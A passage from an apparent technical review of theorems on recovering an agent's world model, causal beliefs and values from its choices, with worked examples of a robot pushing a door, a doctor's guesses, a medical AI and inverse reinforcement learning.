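The bound is much less useful for rare events. If *p* is 0.001, the bound at a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.0033, more than three times *p*. With ten tries, a perfect robot would bet on no successes whenever *p* was below 6.7%, and the observer would record every such probability as zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited competence or short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

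### Goals that the next step decides

The extraction needs goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal whose success depends only on the next state, but has no guaranteed competence at longer goals. They prove that its policy puts no limits on the probability of any single transition. Their proof uses environments where every action has the same effects. Every policy is optimal in such an environment, so any policy an observer sees is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 for a given transition.

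Such a policy still contains some information. If the robot wants to be through the door at the next step and chooses to push instead of pull, pushing must be at least as likely to work as pulling. So pushing can't have a 20% chance of working if pulling has a 70% chance, even though each figure is possible on its own. If the observer already knew that pulling works 60% of the time, the choice would show that pushing works at least 60% of the time.

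Longer goals avoid this dependence because both alternatives concern the same transition. The chances of at most *k* successes and of more than *k* add up to one, so the robot compares each with one half rather than with the unknown chance that some other action will work. Even with a single push, if the robot prefers the alternative where it gets through to the one where it doesn't, *p* must be at least one half.

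### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. Each agent learned a model of the environment from a record of random actions, then used the model to plan. The records ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents trained at each length. The method had access only to the agents' policies.

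These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities for some of the record lengths and maximum depths:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Agents with more experience gave better estimates. Deeper goals helped at first but made little difference beyond a depth of about 100. At that depth the method had probably recovered the agent's own model quite precisely, and the remaining error came from that model. An agent that has seen only 500 steps is wrong about many transitions, and deeper goals cannot correct those errors.

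Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. But all of them planned with an explicit model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on agents without one, the kind Brooks and his critics disagree about.

### The true environment or the agent's own model

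The theorem concerns the true environment because it assumes the agent is competent there. An agent can have a low failure rate only if its choices fit the real probabilities. Richens and colleagues contrast this with theorems like Savage's, which fit beliefs and utilities to behaviour regardless of what the agent has learned. Some beliefs and utilities may rationalise even a completely random policy, though an agent needs no knowledge of the world to act at random.

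Suppose the robot wrongly believes that its pushes work 60% of the time. With ten tries it will switch at *k* = 6, and an observer who assumes it is competent will conclude that *p* is about 0.6. But the robot is far from competent. When *k* is 5, it turns right and aims for more than five successes, which gives it a 4.7% chance instead of the 95.3% chance it would have had by turning left, so its failure rate on this goal is 95%. The observer can't tell this from the robot's turns, because a competent robot with a looser door would make the same ones. To find out, the observer would have to let the robot push and count its successes, or test the door directly.

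To recover the agent's beliefs, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, with both calculated using the agent's own model. The same algorithm then returns the agent's subjective model, with the same bound on the error. For the mistaken robot it still returns about 0.6, which is correct as an estimate of what the robot believes.

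This version assumes that the agent has a model and acts more or less consistently with it. It still requires less than Savage does, because the agent can be an imperfect planner and the observer needs to know only the agent's first move for each goal, not how it ranks all conceivable acts.

The observer also has to assume something about the agent's desires. Suppose the robot correctly believes that *p* is 0.3, but it finds the room behind the door unpleasant and values success at the "at most *k*" alternative three times as much as success at the other. It will turn left as soon as the chance of at most *k* successes exceeds 25%, which happens at *k* = 2 instead of 3. An observer who assumes that the robot values both alternatives equally will mistake this difference in desire for a difference in belief, as with the bets on rain.

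Here, however, more tries reduce the mistake. With 1,000 tries, the same robot would switch at about 290 instead of 300, and the observer would infer a belief of 0.29. A robot that values one alternative three times as much will never choose an option less than a third as good as the best one, so this bias has the same effect as a failure rate of two thirds. The bound shrinks with depth for any failure rate below 1. More tries help because the robot believes each push is an independent try with the same chance of success. They can't help with Mr Smith's beliefs about his wife's operation, which will happen only once.

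Successfully extracting transition probabilities from an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent plans with them. The method can also miss things the agent knows. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a good model may plan so badly that it fails the competence test, in which case examining its internal activity might reveal more.

### Agents that choose at random

Many AI systems choose partly at random, which the original theorem does not cover. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents if their failure rate is below one half.

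The limit exists because an agent can choose by tossing a coin. The chances of the two alternatives add up to one, so an agent that turns left or right at random succeeds half the time, whatever *k* is. The best possible chance of success is at most 1, so this agent's failure rate on these goals is at most one half, even though its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

An agent with a lower failure rate has to favour the better alternative whenever the two differ enough. With a failure rate of 0.1, the robot at the sticky door must turn right at least 74% of the time when *k* is 2, and left at least 78% of the time when *k* is 3. The observer finds the largest *k* at which the robot turns right at least as often as left, and divides that *k* by the number of tries.

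The bound on the error is weaker for agents that can choose at random. For *p* = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.18 with 25 tries and 0.074 with 100, compared with 0.097 and 0.048 for agents that never choose at random. Cifuentes finds this reasonable, since an agent can mix two strategies instead of learning exactly which is better. But the error still goes to zero as the number of tries grows, so even an agent that randomises can't be competent at these goals unless its policy reflects the probabilities.

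*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also allows random choices and requires the agent to do well only on average over the goals used in the extraction. The observer adds up the robot's probabilities of turning right over all values of *k*, subtracts one half and divides by the number of tries. If the robot always turns right for *k* = 0, 1 and 2 and left after that, the estimate is (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25.

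Nayebi's result fits the experiment better than the original theorem does, because the agents in the experiment failed completely at some goals but did well on average. However, its bound applies only to the average error over all transitions, so an agent with low average regret can still be entirely wrong about a few of them. One part of the bound is also proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper.

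### Agents that cannot see the state

Cifuentes also proves that the bound for random policies holds when the agent can't see the state of its environment, even if every state looks the same to it. At first, it seems impossible to learn how often a door opens from the choices of a robot that can't tell the door from the rest of the warehouse.

The proof works because the robot doesn't need to find the door deliberately. With no deadline, it will sooner or later push the door ten times even if it wanders and acts at random, and the number of times it gets through follows the same probabilities as before. The only decision that matters is whether to turn left or right at the start. To get that right for every *k*, the robot has to act as if it knew how *p* compares with various thresholds.

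The result therefore depends on stating the goals in terms of hidden states. The robot is told to get through the door at most three times, although it may never know whether it has done so. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd, and that the result no longer holds if the goals concern only what the agent observes. If everything looks the same, all policies are equally good at producing a given series of observations, so an optimal agent does not need to know anything about the door. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

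It is also unclear how such an agent could become competent. If all states look alike, it can't learn from its observations how often the door opens. It would need some other source of information, such as feedback on which goals it had achieved. The theorem shows what a competent agent's policy must reveal, but not that an agent in this position could learn to be competent.

Nayebi concludes that when the state is hidden, low regret does not reveal the transition probabilities unless the observer makes further assumptions. This is compatible with the earlier result, despite appearing to contradict it, because the two results use different goals. Nayebi's goals concern future observations, and different hidden worlds can produce the same observations. Nayebi does show that a competent agent's memory must separate histories that call for clearly different predictions about what it will observe.

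The agents in all these theorems are told their task. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier results recover a world model by changing the stated task and seeing how the policy changes. An agent that has to work out its situation from experience isn't told its task, so any information it has about the world must be in its memory.

### Simpler goals

The goals in the original proof are long when written out. Ten pushes can produce at most three successes in 176 different orders, and more than three in 848. Each order is a separate sequence of sub-goals, so the robot has to handle a goal with 1,024 alternatives.

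Cifuentes shows that goals with two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. At the sticky door, the chance of two successes in a row is 9%, of ten failures 2.8%, and of three successes 2.7%. A perfect robot will therefore choose two successes over ten failures, which shows that *p* is above about 0.245, and ten failures over three successes, which shows that *p* is below about 0.302.

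As the runs get longer, the error shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, which is faster than the 1/√*n* of the original bound. Cifuentes proves this for agents that never choose at random and are either perfect or, with somewhat deeper goals, have a failure rate below one half. Richens and colleagues used similar runs of successes and failures in their experiment, but had a weaker guarantee for them.

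These goals are simpler to state, but an agent's competence at them is harder to check. The chance of 100 failures in a row at the sticky door is about 3 in 10 quadrillion, so nobody could measure an agent's failure rate on such a goal by counting its successes, and an agent could hardly learn from them either. The original goals avoid this problem because one of the two alternatives always has at least a 50% chance.

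### Agents that are competent only in places

All these results require an agent to be competent across a whole family of goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that this is unrealistic in a large environment, where an agent will know some parts well and others badly. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent without memory will exceed that rate at some depth.

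The proof uses a goal that the agent has less than the best possible chance of achieving, and sets the agent a new goal of achieving it repeatedly, returning to the start each time. If the agent's chance of achieving the original goal once is 95% of the best possible, its chance of achieving it 14 times in a row is less than half of the best possible. If its chance of achieving it once is 99% of the best possible, the same happens after 69 repetitions.

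This weakens the claim that even an incompetent agent reveals its environment if its goals are deep enough, because an agent may not be able to keep its failure rate constant as the goals get deeper. But the proof assumes that the agent makes the same mistake every time. Even without memory, a goal-conditioned agent could act differently when its goal is to do something 14 times instead of once. The extraction also doesn't need competence at goals of this kind. For example, a robot with no deadline isn't penalized for taking a poor route back to the door.

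Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time by having the agent choose between a goal of exactly *r* successes and a goal of exactly *r* + 1. At the sticky door, three successes in ten tries have a 26.7% chance, compared with 23.3% for two and 20.0% for four. A perfect robot therefore prefers three to either two or four, which shows that *p* is between 3/11 (0.273) and 4/11 (0.364). With a failure rate of 0.1, the range widens to between 0.252 and 0.388.

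For agents with a failure rate below one half on these goals, the error is at most

1 / (2(*N* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)) + *δp*(1 − *p*) / (1 − 2*δ*),

where *N* is the number of tries. With 100 tries, *p* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.1, this is about 0.032, which is better than the 0.048 from the original theorem. But the second term doesn't shrink with more tries. It stays at 0.026, and by 300 tries the original bound is the smaller of the two. The advantage is greatest when the agent is nearly perfect. With a failure rate of 0.01, the new bound is 0.007 after 100 tries.

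To certify a transition, Lu and colleagues' algorithm computes the range of probabilities that would make all the agent's choices good enough, then checks whether the true probability is in that range. The observer must therefore know the true probability, or have a reliable estimate of it from a simulator or from data, so the certificate is useful for auditing the agent but not for learning about an unknown environment. An observer who knows the true probability could instead compare it directly with the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. The algorithm uses only the agent's first move, so it can't establish whether the agent would carry out the rest of its plan.

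In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Lu and colleagues trained ten agents on 4,000 random steps each and examined transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. With *n* set to 100, the algorithm certified 29% of these transitions at a failure rate of 0.1 and only 7% at 0.01. The recovered probabilities were more accurate for certified transitions than for the rest. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often went in circles when the goals were a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

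An observer who assumes that an agent is competent in some world other than the real one can be badly misled. The robot that believes its pushes work 60% of the time would be fully competent in a world where they did, so this false model makes everything it does look rational. Lu and colleagues calculate how wrong such a model must be. Suppose the best possible chance of achieving goals that take at most ten steps is 90%, and an agent has less than half that chance. Any model in which the agent achieves nine tenths of the best possible chance must then misplace at least 1.9% of the probability for some action in some state. This minimum is smaller for longer goals, so a model can be closer to the truth and still make a failing agent look competent.

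The theorem also states that an observer can always construct such a model, but the proof shows only how wrong the model would have to be. Some failures can't be explained by a false belief about the environment. For example, if the goal is to turn left now and the robot turns right, it fails no matter what the environment is like.

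## Causal beliefs and behaviour in changed environments

The robot's choices at the sticky door reveal how likely its pushes are to work, but not what it thinks would happen if somebody oiled the hinges. To predict an agent's behaviour after a change like this, which it did not make, an observer needs to know the agent's causal beliefs. The most direct way to learn them is to change the environment and see how the agent responds.

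### Why correlations do not settle causes

Suppose half the patients in a hospital sleep badly. Of these, 80% are anxious, compared with 20% of the patients who sleep well, so 80% of anxious patients sleep badly. A doctor who knows this could still believe either that bad sleep makes people anxious or that anxiety keeps them awake.

Now the hospital gives everyone a pill that guarantees a good night's sleep and does nothing else. If bad sleep causes anxiety, the share of anxious patients will fall from 50% to 20%. If anxiety causes bad sleep, it will stay at 50%. Two doctors who disagree about which causes which make the same predictions about every patient until the hospital introduces the pill.

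A causal Bayesian network is a standard way to write down such beliefs. It has a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. An intervention replaces one table and leaves the others unchanged. The pill replaces the table for sleep, and this affects anxiety only if an arrow runs from sleep to anxiety. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) mentions a voter who sees interest rates and prices rise together and blames the central bank for the inflation it is trying to fight.

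An agent that learns only from records of someone else's actions may be unable to learn what those actions do, even if the records are unlimited. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, gives two reasons. The person may never have tried some actions, or may have acted on information missing from the records. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the drug can look useless in records that omit how sick each patient was. Yu also constructs a family of environments with two actions in which any agent that learns only from records must do worse than the best possible policy in at least one environment. A single informative experiment would let the agent choose the best action in every one.

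### Recovering a causal model from an agent that adapts

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an observer can recover a causal model from an agent that adapts well enough to changes in its environment. In their setup, the agent makes a single decision, perhaps after seeing some of the environment's variables. The decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis. The observer knows the agent's utility function, which depends on both the decision and the environment.

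The changes are local interventions. Each applies a fixed rule to a variable's value, such as setting it to a constant or flipping it, regardless of the other variables. Hiding information from the agent also counts as an intervention. The observer can mix interventions, so that one happens with probability *q* and another otherwise, and always tells the agent which mixture is being used.

If the agent responds optimally to every mixture, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences its utility. This holds for almost all decision problems in which the best decision depends on the environment. The exceptions involve exact coincidences, such as when one variable affects how widely another varies but never its average, and the agent's utility depends only on that average.

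The proof relies on finding the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor guesses whether a patient is anxious and gains 1 unit if the guess is correct.

1. The observer tells her that the patient is on a noisy ward where everyone sleeps badly, and she guesses "anxious". The observer then adds that, with probability *q*, the patient will receive a drug that removes all anxiety. If she gives anxiety a probability of *p* on the noisy ward, its chance is now (1 − *q*) × *p*, and she changes her guess when this falls to one half. If she switches at *q* = 0.375, then *p* is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

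2. The observer tells her that the patient has taken the sleeping pill instead, and she guesses "not anxious". This time, the observer adds that with probability *q* something will make the patient anxious for certain. The chance of anxiety is now *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*. If she again switches at 0.375, she must think that a patient who sleeps well has a 0.2 chance of being anxious.

3. The observer leaves the patient's sleep alone, and she is indifferent between the two guesses. She therefore gives anxiety a 50% chance. This must be an average of 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by her probabilities for bad and good sleep, so she thinks that half of all patients sleep badly.

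The observer now has her whole model, including how common she thinks bad sleep is, although she never made a guess about sleep. A doctor who thought that anxiety causes bad sleep would have given anxiety a 50% chance in all three cases. This doctor's guesses would not have revealed anything else she believed about sleep, because sleep would not have influenced her utility. The third step also assumes that nothing else affects both sleep and anxiety. In the general theorem, the variables must include all such common causes.

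The observer needs to know the utility because desires can offset beliefs here too. If a correct guess of "anxious" were worth three times as much to the doctor as a correct guess of "not anxious", she would switch when the chance of anxiety fell to one quarter. If she believed *p* was 0.4, she would switch at *q* = 0.375. In this example, the observer can check her utility by telling her that an intervention will determine whether the patient is anxious, with a stated probability of anxiety. A doctor who values both correct guesses equally changes her guess at one half, and a doctor who values a correct guess of "anxious" three times as much changes hers at one quarter. The stated probability replaces the doctor's own beliefs, as in the imaginary lotteries for Mr Smith, but somebody could actually carry out these interventions.

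As with the robot, an observer who assumes that the doctor chooses optimally by her own model learns what she believes. If the observer instead assumes that her guesses have low regret after each change, the observer learns what is true. Richens and Everitt make the second assumption, so their theorem is about the true environment. They call it a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem because the policies determine a causal model, not just a function from states to actions.

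The assumption is strong, since the agent has to adapt to every local intervention on every variable. The theorem also excludes most control problems, in which the agent acts on the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to them.

### Imperfect agents and noisy answers

Suppose the doctor's guesses can fall short of the best by up to 0.1 units on average. She might then change her guess when the chance of anxiety is anywhere between 45% and 55%. If she switches at *q* = 0.375 on the noisy ward, the observer can conclude only that *p* is between 0.72 and 0.88. If this shortfall, called regret, is at most 0.05, the range narrows to 0.76–0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the largest possible error in each recovered probability is roughly proportional to the regret.

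Weak causal links are the first to become undetectable. If bad sleep raised the chance of anxiety only from 78% to 82%, the ranges for the two cases would overlap at a regret of 0.1, and the observer couldn't confirm that sleep affects anxiety. Richens and Everitt's method leaves out any arrow the observer can't confirm, so the recovered graph may omit some causes but contains no false ones.

They also tested a simple version of the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden, two-valued variables. The method had to work out which variable caused the other, and the probabilities involved, from a simulated agent's choices between two decisions. The agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention, the method still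 identified the causal direction correctly in about 90% of environments, whereas guessing would be right in half. The errors appeared to grow less than proportionally with regret.

These results are encouraging for the observer's method, but they are not evidence that trained AI systems adapt this well. Richens and Everitt computed each agent's policy from the true environment, so the agents did not have to learn anything.

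The theorem also assumes that the observer can learn the agent's exact policy after each intervention. In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem the case where each experiment yields only one action, which the agent may have chosen at random. The utility is known, each variable has two values, and the agent has a given maximum regret. The goal is to find how many experiments would determine the graph and the probabilities to within a chosen error, and how this number depends on the regret. Levine suggests starting with two variables, where researchers can compute the identified set exactly.

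In the sleep example, if the doctor answers consistently, the observer can halve the range of possible switching points with each question and locate the point to within about 0.001 after ten questions. Richens and Everitt's algorithm instead draws values of *q* at random and counts how often each decision occurs. After 1,000 questions, the estimate of 0.8 would typically be off by about 0.02. If the doctor also has some regret, part of the error will remain however many questions the observer asks. With a maximum regret of 0.1, *p* could still be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88.

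### Preferences over interventions

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) assume that the observer has the agent's complete ranking of interventions, much as Savage's observer has a complete ranking of acts. They don't assume that the observer knows the agent's utility. For a central banker, the ranking would compare "set the interest rate to 5%" with "set it to 3%". It would also cover conditional plans, such as "if inflation is above 4%, set the rate to 5%", and interventions that no central banker could carry out, such as setting the unemployment rate directly.

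An observer learns an agent's causal beliefs from pairs of interventions that the agent is indifferent between. Suppose in a given situation she doesn't care whether someone sets the interest rate to 5%, or sets it to 5% and also fixes unemployment at 6%. A natural explanation is that she expects a rate of 5% to lead to 6% unemployment, so the extra intervention would change nothing.

Halpern and Piermont's axioms make such inferences consistent. For example, setting a variable to the value it already has must make no difference to her, and no variable may affect itself through a loop of causes. She must also be certain how the variables would respond given the outside factors, so all her uncertainty is about those factors. Halpern and Piermont prove that a ranking satisfies the axioms exactly when she can be represented as maximising expected utility with some causal model, some probabilities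 for the outside factors and some utility for the outcomes.

The causal model is unique if and only if, in every situation she considers possible and for every intervention, each remaining variable has exactly one value at which she is indifferent to someone fixing it. This condition fails if she does not care about unemployment, because she would be equally happy for someone to fix it at 4%, 6% or 10%, and the observer couldn't tell which of these she expects.

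Even when the causal model is unique, the ranking does not determine her probabilities for the outside factors. Suppose one of these factors is whether there will be an oil shock, which no intervention in the ranking can change but her utility may depend on. As with the bets on dry weather, the observer can assign a higher probability to a shock, scale down all her utilities in that case, and still fit the same ranking. The ranking can show what she thinks a higher interest rate would do during an oil shock without showing how likely she thinks a shock is.

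### Whether people's beliefs fit a causal model

Applying Halpern and Piermont's method to real people would take an impractically large number of choices. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a less demanding approach that Ellis and Thysen published in 2025. It covers agents who control one variable and care about one outcome, such as an employee who chooses how hard to work and cares only about her pay. An observer who knows her utility can partly identify her causal graph if her choices follow a particular random pattern and the graph satisfies a further restriction. Graphs remain indistinguishable if they have the same confounders (variables that she thinks influence both her action and something else) and the same shortest causal paths to her pay. The approach assumes that people make no mistakes when they fit a causal model to what they have seen.

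Ambuehl and Huang (2025) instead asked people directly about their beliefs, to test whether those beliefs fit any causal model. According to the review by Ambuehl and colleagues, participants spent 100 rounds interacting with a system of three binary variables. They then stated how likely each value was, with and without interventions on the other variables. Ambuehl and Huang checked whether these answers could come from a single causal graph fitted to the data, or from a weighted average of several graphs, which would reflect a participant's uncertainty about which graph was right.

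The sleep example shows that this test excludes many beliefs. If bad sleep causes anxiety, making people sleep badly instead of well raises the rate of anxiety by 60 percentage points. If anxiety causes bad sleep, making people anxious raises the rate of bad sleep by 60 points. Someone who gives each graph a 50% chance of being right should expect a rise of 30 points from each intervention. In any weighted average, the two effects add up to at most 60 points, so a person who expects 50 points from each fails the test.

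Participants' answers were about three times closer to the best weighted average than random answers were. But random answers are a low standard, and much of the variation remained unexplained, so the causal model an observer attributes to a person may be tidier than what she believes. How participants were asked about their beliefs also mattered. The probabilities they stated predicted their choices well, but the causal diagrams they drew predicted neither their choices nor their stated probabilities.

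### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer has often seen an agent only in its usual environment and wants to predict what it will do in another. Bellot and colleagues study how far this is possible for an agent that maximises expected utility according to a causal model. They assume that the agent is grounded in the usual environment, meaning that its model gives the right probability for every combination of observed outcomes under each decision. They also assume that the observer knows these probabilities, which requires the agent to have tried every decision.

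Their medical AI is grounded, but the two causal models that fit everything it has seen disagree about which treatment is better once a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure. An observer can work out how far such models can differ by dividing the patients into two groups. In the original data, 40% of patients already have the blood pressure that the second drug would give everyone. Treatment 0 works for half of them and treatment 1 works for all of them. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment at that blood pressure, so a model can make any claim about them:

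| | Successes among the 40% already at that level, as a share of all patients | Possible successes among the other 60%, as a share of all patients | Success rate if everyone takes the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 0 to 60% | 20% to 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0 to 60% | 40% to 100% |

Bellot and colleagues define an agent's preference gap as the difference in expected utility between two decisions, according to the agent's own model. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the AI might choose either treatment. Without any data, each gap could have been as low as −1, so the data narrow the range of possible gaps but don't rule out either decision.

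In general, the observer can rule out a decision if and only if some other decision is better even in the least favourable comparison. Write *P*₀ and *P*₁ for the probabilities under the two treatments, and *z* for the blood pressure that the second drug produces. If the AI sees nothing about the patient before it decides, the observer can rule out treatment 0 when

*P*₁(success and *z*) > *P*₀(success and *z*) + 1 − *P*₀(*z*).

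The left side is the lowest possible success rate of treatment 1 after the change (0.4 in the example), and the right side is the highest possible success rate of treatment 0 (0.8). If 80% of patients had already been at that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the two sides would have been 0.8 and 0.6, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. With these success rates, the observer can rule it out whenever more than two thirds of patients are already at that level. An agent's behaviour after a change is easier to predict when the change produces conditions that the agent has often met.

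Seeing the agent in more environments also narrows the range. If the agent is grounded in several environments where experimenters have fixed different variables, the observer can use the most informative data for each side of the comparison.

The agent also has to know what has changed. If it knows only that something about how blood pressure arises is different, the preference gap can be as low as −1 for either treatment, whatever the observer has seen. Telling the agent more about the new patients can tighten these bounds. Bellot and colleagues imagine moving it to an older population in which 90% of patients have the relevant blood pressure instead of 40%. If the agent knows this figure, the gap in favour of treatment 1 cannot be lower than about −0.55. The bound for treatment 0 is still −1, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

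### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Real agents may have slightly wrong beliefs or pursue something slightly different from the utility that the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much such departures would widen the range in the example with the second drug:

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
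| The AI's probabilities match the data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| They may differ from the data by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| They match, but the AI may have a different idea of success in up to 10% of successful cases | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| They match, but the AI's idea of success could be anything | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues found the values in the second row by trying random probabilities close to the real ones. The true limits are a little lower, at −0.6 and −0.9, which result from moving 0.1 of the probability in the least favourable way under each treatment.

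The last two rows concern desires. The observer measures success by a biological marker of the disease, but the AI may have developed its own standard during training. If at least 90% of the successes by the marker are also successes by the AI's standard, the observer still learns something from the data. If the observer knows of no connection between the standards, the AI's behaviour in the old environment does not limit what it might prefer in the new one.

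Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that notices a difference between two decisions only if that difference exceeds some threshold. To rule out a decision, the observer must then show that another is better by more than this threshold.

Further causal assumptions can narrow the range instead. If the observer knew that the AI believed nothing else influenced both blood pressure and recovery, they could apply the success rates from the 40% of patients to everyone. Treatment 0 would then work for 50% and treatment 1 for 100%, and the AI would choose treatment 1. But the AI's behaviour so far does not show whether it has this causal belief.

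### Whether the agent thinks it is being fair or causing harm

An agent may have beliefs about what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances. By one common definition, a decision is fair to someone if the result would have been just as good had they belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer can tell if an agent believes its own decisions are fair in this sense.

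They prove that an observer can never tell from an agent's behaviour whether it thinks it is being fair. Suppose a lender's decisions lead to a good outcome for 70% of the applicants in one group. The lender might believe that none of these people, or all of them, would have had a good outcome if they had belonged to the other group. So it might believe that switching groups would change their rate of good outcomes by anything from −70 to +30 percentage points. This range always spans 100 points and includes zero, so the observer can't conclude that the lender thinks it is being unfair, or even that it thinks it is close to fair.

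Behaviour reveals more about perceived harm. A decision harms someone, on the definition that Bellot and colleagues use, if they would have been better off under a default decision. Take treatment 0 as the default in the original environment, where it works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 works for 60%. From these two figures alone, the AI could believe that treatment 1 harms nobody, because it works for everyone whom treatment 0 would have helped. It could also believe that treatment 1 harms 40% of patients, if it fails for exactly those people. (The general formula in the preprint gives the same range here but needs correcting, because it would put the harm at 100% if both treatments worked for everyone.)

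Blood pressure data can narrow this range. If the treatments do not affect blood pressure, treatment 1 can't harm the 40% of patients for whom it always works. The remaining patients whom treatment 0 helps make up only 20% of all patients, so the perceived harm is at most 20%. An AI that does more good on average may still believe that it harms a fifth of its patients, and an observer can't tell from its choices whether it believes this.

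### New goals and new environments

The two models of the medical AI give the same probabilities for every combination of blood pressure and recovery under each treatment. The AI would therefore recommend the same treatment under either model for any goal that concerns these outcomes, whether it is to cure the disease, change the patient's blood pressure or do both. An observer could not learn which model the AI holds, however many such goals they set it in the original environment. Once the second drug arrives, the two models can lead to different recommendations. Similarly, the two doctors who disagree about sleep and anxiety would make the same decisions for any goal until the sleeping pill arrives.

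An agent needs to know more to act well in new environments than in a fixed one, where it needs to know only how things turn out there. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with a correct causal model can work out the best policy for any goal that depends on the variables in the model, before and after a change. They also prove that an agent that adapts perfectly to every local change, even with a single goal, must have a correct causal model of everything relevant to that goal. Such an agent therefore knows enough to pursue other goals that depend on the same variables. However, an agent can be perfect at every goal in one environment without knowing what would happen in another.

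This is consistent with the theorem on sequences of sub-goals. There, an observer can learn the effects of a robot's pushes just by setting it new goals, because the pushes are the robot's own actions and it has to know their effects to choose well in its usual environment. Similarly, if the medical AI could prescribe the second drug itself, the drug's effects would be among its transition probabilities, and the observer could choose goals that reveal what the AI believes about them. But when someone else introduces the drug, an AI that has performed well at every goal in its old hospital could still hold either model, and might choose the wrong treatment.

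## Inferring beliefs and values together

The doctor's guesses revealed her beliefs about sleep and anxiety because the observer knew how much a correct guess was worth to her. Often an observer knows neither what an agent wants nor what it believes. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities, leaving only the reward to be inferred from its behaviour.

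Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. But some drivers take a slow road because they don't know about a new bypass, and an observer who assumes they know every road will conclude that they prefer the slow one.

### A reward for every model of the world

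Consider an agent that takes better actions more often but not always. Write *V*(*s*) for the total reward it expects from state *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the total if it starts with action *a*. In one common behavioural model, it takes each action with probability

π(*a*|*s*) = exp((*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)) / λ),

where λ controls how random its choices are. (*V* includes a bonus for varied choices, which makes the probabilities add up to one.) *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this model causal entropy maximisation, and suggests that it suits agents that avoid plans in which a small mistake would be costly.

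Taking logarithms gives *Q*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*). But *Q*(*s*, *a*) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE_T[*V*(*s′*)]. Here γ is the discount factor, and E_T is the average over next states according to the agent's model *T*. Therefore

*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*) − γE_T[*V*(*s′*)].

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this formula gives the only reward that produces a given policy and given values *V*(*s*). The result holds for any choice of *V*(*s*) and any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. They take *T* to be the true dynamics, but the algebra works for any *T*. So for every model of the world, however false, there are rewards that fit the policy perfectly.

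Suppose a woman owns a cactus. If she waters it one week, it is wilting the next, and if she doesn't, it is healthy. She believes the opposite. A healthy plant is worth 4 units a week to her and a wilting one nothing. She expects watering to gain her 4 units next week, which are worth 2 to her now if γ = 0.5. With λ = 1, she therefore waters it with probability *e*² / (1 + *e*²), or 88%, so it is usually wilting.

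An observer who assumes that she knows how cacti work must explain the watering by what she wants. All the rows in this table fit her 88% exactly, but they lead to different predictions about what she would do if she read a care label, or if she had a fern and knew that it needed water:

| What she believes about watering a cactus | What she wants | Waters the cactus after reading the label | Waters the fern |
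|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the plant healthy | A healthy plant, worth 4 | 12% | 88% |
| It makes the plant wilt | A wilting plant, worth 4 | 88% | 12% |
| It makes the plant wilt | A healthy plant, worth 4, and the pleasure of watering, also worth 4 | 88% | 99.8% |
| Anything at all | Only the pleasure of watering, worth 2 | 88% | 88% |

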